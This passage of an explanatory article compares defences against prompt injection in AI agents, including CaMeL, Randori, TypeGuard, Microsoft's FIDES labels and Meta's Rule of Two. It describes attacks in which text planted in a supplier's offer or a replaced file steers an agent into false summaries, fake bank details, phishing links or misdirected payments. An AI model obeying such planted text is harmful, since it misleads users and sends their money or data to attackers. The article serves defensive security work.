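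The results on usefulness are more encouraging. On a separate set of professional tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate for those two by less than one further point. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests with no policies switched on, and strict policies halved CaMeL's banking results.

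*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even the restricted Python that CaMeL's interpreter runs makes it hard to prove where information goes, and recommends a language designed for security. Garby and colleagues built one, with computer-checked proofs that data can't go where its labels forbid unless a program explicitly allows it. They also found that CaMeL's labels miss some indirect leaks, in which a secret affects which steps run or whether the program has to restart.

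Their agent, Randori, completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Randori first tries its plan on a simulated copy of the bank account, so it can correct mistakes before it touches real data. The planner can also declare in advance that it will accept a particular piece of untrusted data. When the researchers removed this option, Randori with Qwen3.7-plus completed 30 runs instead of 36. Across three models, the defense failed in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had replaced the file.

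TypeGuard, a later system, still trades task completion for security. According to Garby and colleagues, it completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's developers concluded that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, lists newer systems that track influence more finely, including Agent-Sentry, which checks whether untrusted text has affected the sensitive values in a tool call. Finer tracking could reduce false alarms, but it can't help when the user wants untrusted text to determine a sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment.

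### Labels in Microsoft's developer tools

Some products now include FIDES, but so far only as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that developers could switch it on in Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on a setting for it in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a text window, but the setting covers only some of the tools in GitHub's connector.

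The connector labels material from public projects as public and untrusted, and material from private projects as private and trusted. If the agent has read both a stranger's public comment and private code, it can't post publicly without review. If it has read only one kind, it can work unattended. This is a sensible compromise, but private material isn't always trustworthy. An employee may paste a customer's email into a private project, and any text planted in the email would then be labeled trusted.

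Agent Framework's default is riskier. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats everything the tool returns as trusted and public, so one missing label can defeat both rules. Microsoft has asked developers whether the framework should treat unlabelled tools as untrusted instead. That would be safer but would break more agents at first, which may be why Microsoft is hesitating.

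Neither announcement extends the labels to Copilot Cowork or to the Copilot in Outlook and Word. For now, the labels are mainly useful to companies that build their own agents.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A company can apply a much simpler rule without any labels. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent working without supervision have no more than two of these properties in one session:

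- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should have a person's approval or another reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its third property also covers harm such as deleting files. A company could remove A from an email assistant by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, remove B by running it in a test account, or restrict C by letting it write only to trusted recipients. The last option suits Alice's request because the finance team is a fixed, trusted group.

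Willison called the rule the best practical advice available while there is no reliable defence against prompt injection. But he objected that Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", because an agent with A and C can still do damage even with no private data to steal. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any system that matters, so an agent without B could change things only in a sandbox or a similarly isolated environment. Meta then changed "safe" to "lower risk".

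Ayzenberg's reply resolves the objection, but it makes B so broad that nearly every useful office agent has it. Most also read outside mail (A) and send messages (C), so the rule will often require human approval, which Meta admits fits badly with agents that run in the background. Like Willison's conditions, the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. A coding agent with B and C but not A could still publish private screenshots without human review.

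Labels allow more than the Rule of Two, under which Alice's agent either has access to outside mail in a session or doesn't. Because FIDES labels follow the data, the agent can have that access and still act freely until it opens something untrusted.

### Labels that are wrong or too broad

All of these guarantees assume correct labels. In their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A real company can't know in advance which fields an attacker will choose, so it would have to mark far more of them, and the agent would probably finish fewer tasks.

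A label can also cover too much. In the Singaporean and Korean meeting task, the notes contained a private remark about suing the other company. If a single label restricts the notes to colleagues, the agent can't send the other company any summary, but if that label includes the other company, the agent can also send it the remark. Someone has to label the remark separately, and the employee who typed it had no reason to think of that.

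### A false summary with correct labels

The planted text in the supplier's offer can't add a recipient, but it can change the summary. The finance team might then receive an email from Alice with a wrong price, a new bank account number or a link to a fake login page, even though every label is correct. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can manipulate the isolated model's answer, and say that a company could require the message text to be trusted too. But then the agent could no longer summarise outside mail, as it was asked to do.

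A narrower rule would help with the links. One policy in the FIDES tests let an agent send Slack messages after reading untrusted text, as long as the messages contained no web addresses. An agent can also state in the message that the summary comes from the supplier's document, so the finance team knows to confirm a new account number before paying.

### When a stranger's text decides the next step

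A plan written in advance works well if the steps are the same whatever the documents contain. In many jobs, though, the steps depend on the documents. For example, an agent told to do everything on a to-do list can't know the steps until it has read the list. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as this kind, including over 40% of those in banking and Slack.

FIDES can handle some of these tasks by limiting the isolated model's answer. For a possible meeting request, the isolated model checks whether the email contains one and can return only "yes" or "no" to the planner. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the details, and the planner passes them to the calendar without seeing them. A stranger can still cause a false appointment, but can't fit new instructions for the planner into a one-word answer. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their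 AgentDojo tests, so its effect on their results is unknown.

The method doesn't work if the user wants the agent to do whatever a document says. Garby and colleagues gave CaMeL such a task with its policies turned off. The planner wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, which gave an attacker the control that the design was supposed to prevent.

### Writing the rules, and the return of the prompt

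Someone also has to write the policies. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels to existing connectors, but for each tool a developer must still describe the format of its results, write a function that labels them, and write or choose a policy. A company with 60 tools would have to do this 60 times and recheck the work when a vendor changes a tool. The policy for Teams has to look up who is in a channel before each message. The CaMeL team lists this work as a limitation of its own system. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to think about security policies.

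When a rule blocks legitimate work, the easiest remedy is to ask the user. Both Microsoft tools and CaMeL can do this. In the banking tests with GPT-5.2, policies reduced CaMeL's completed runs from 32 to 18 of 48. If CaMeL had instead asked for approval once in each of those 14 lost runs, the user would have seen a request in about three out of ten runs, enough to bring back approval fatigue.

These prompts can at least be more informative than most, because the software can identify which data is about to leave and who would see it for the first time. It can ask Alice whether she wants to show the supplier's offer to one named outsider. The prompts should also be rarer in office work than in banking. On AgentDojo's office tasks, turning on the checks lowered FIDES's completion rate only from 63.5% to 59.0%.
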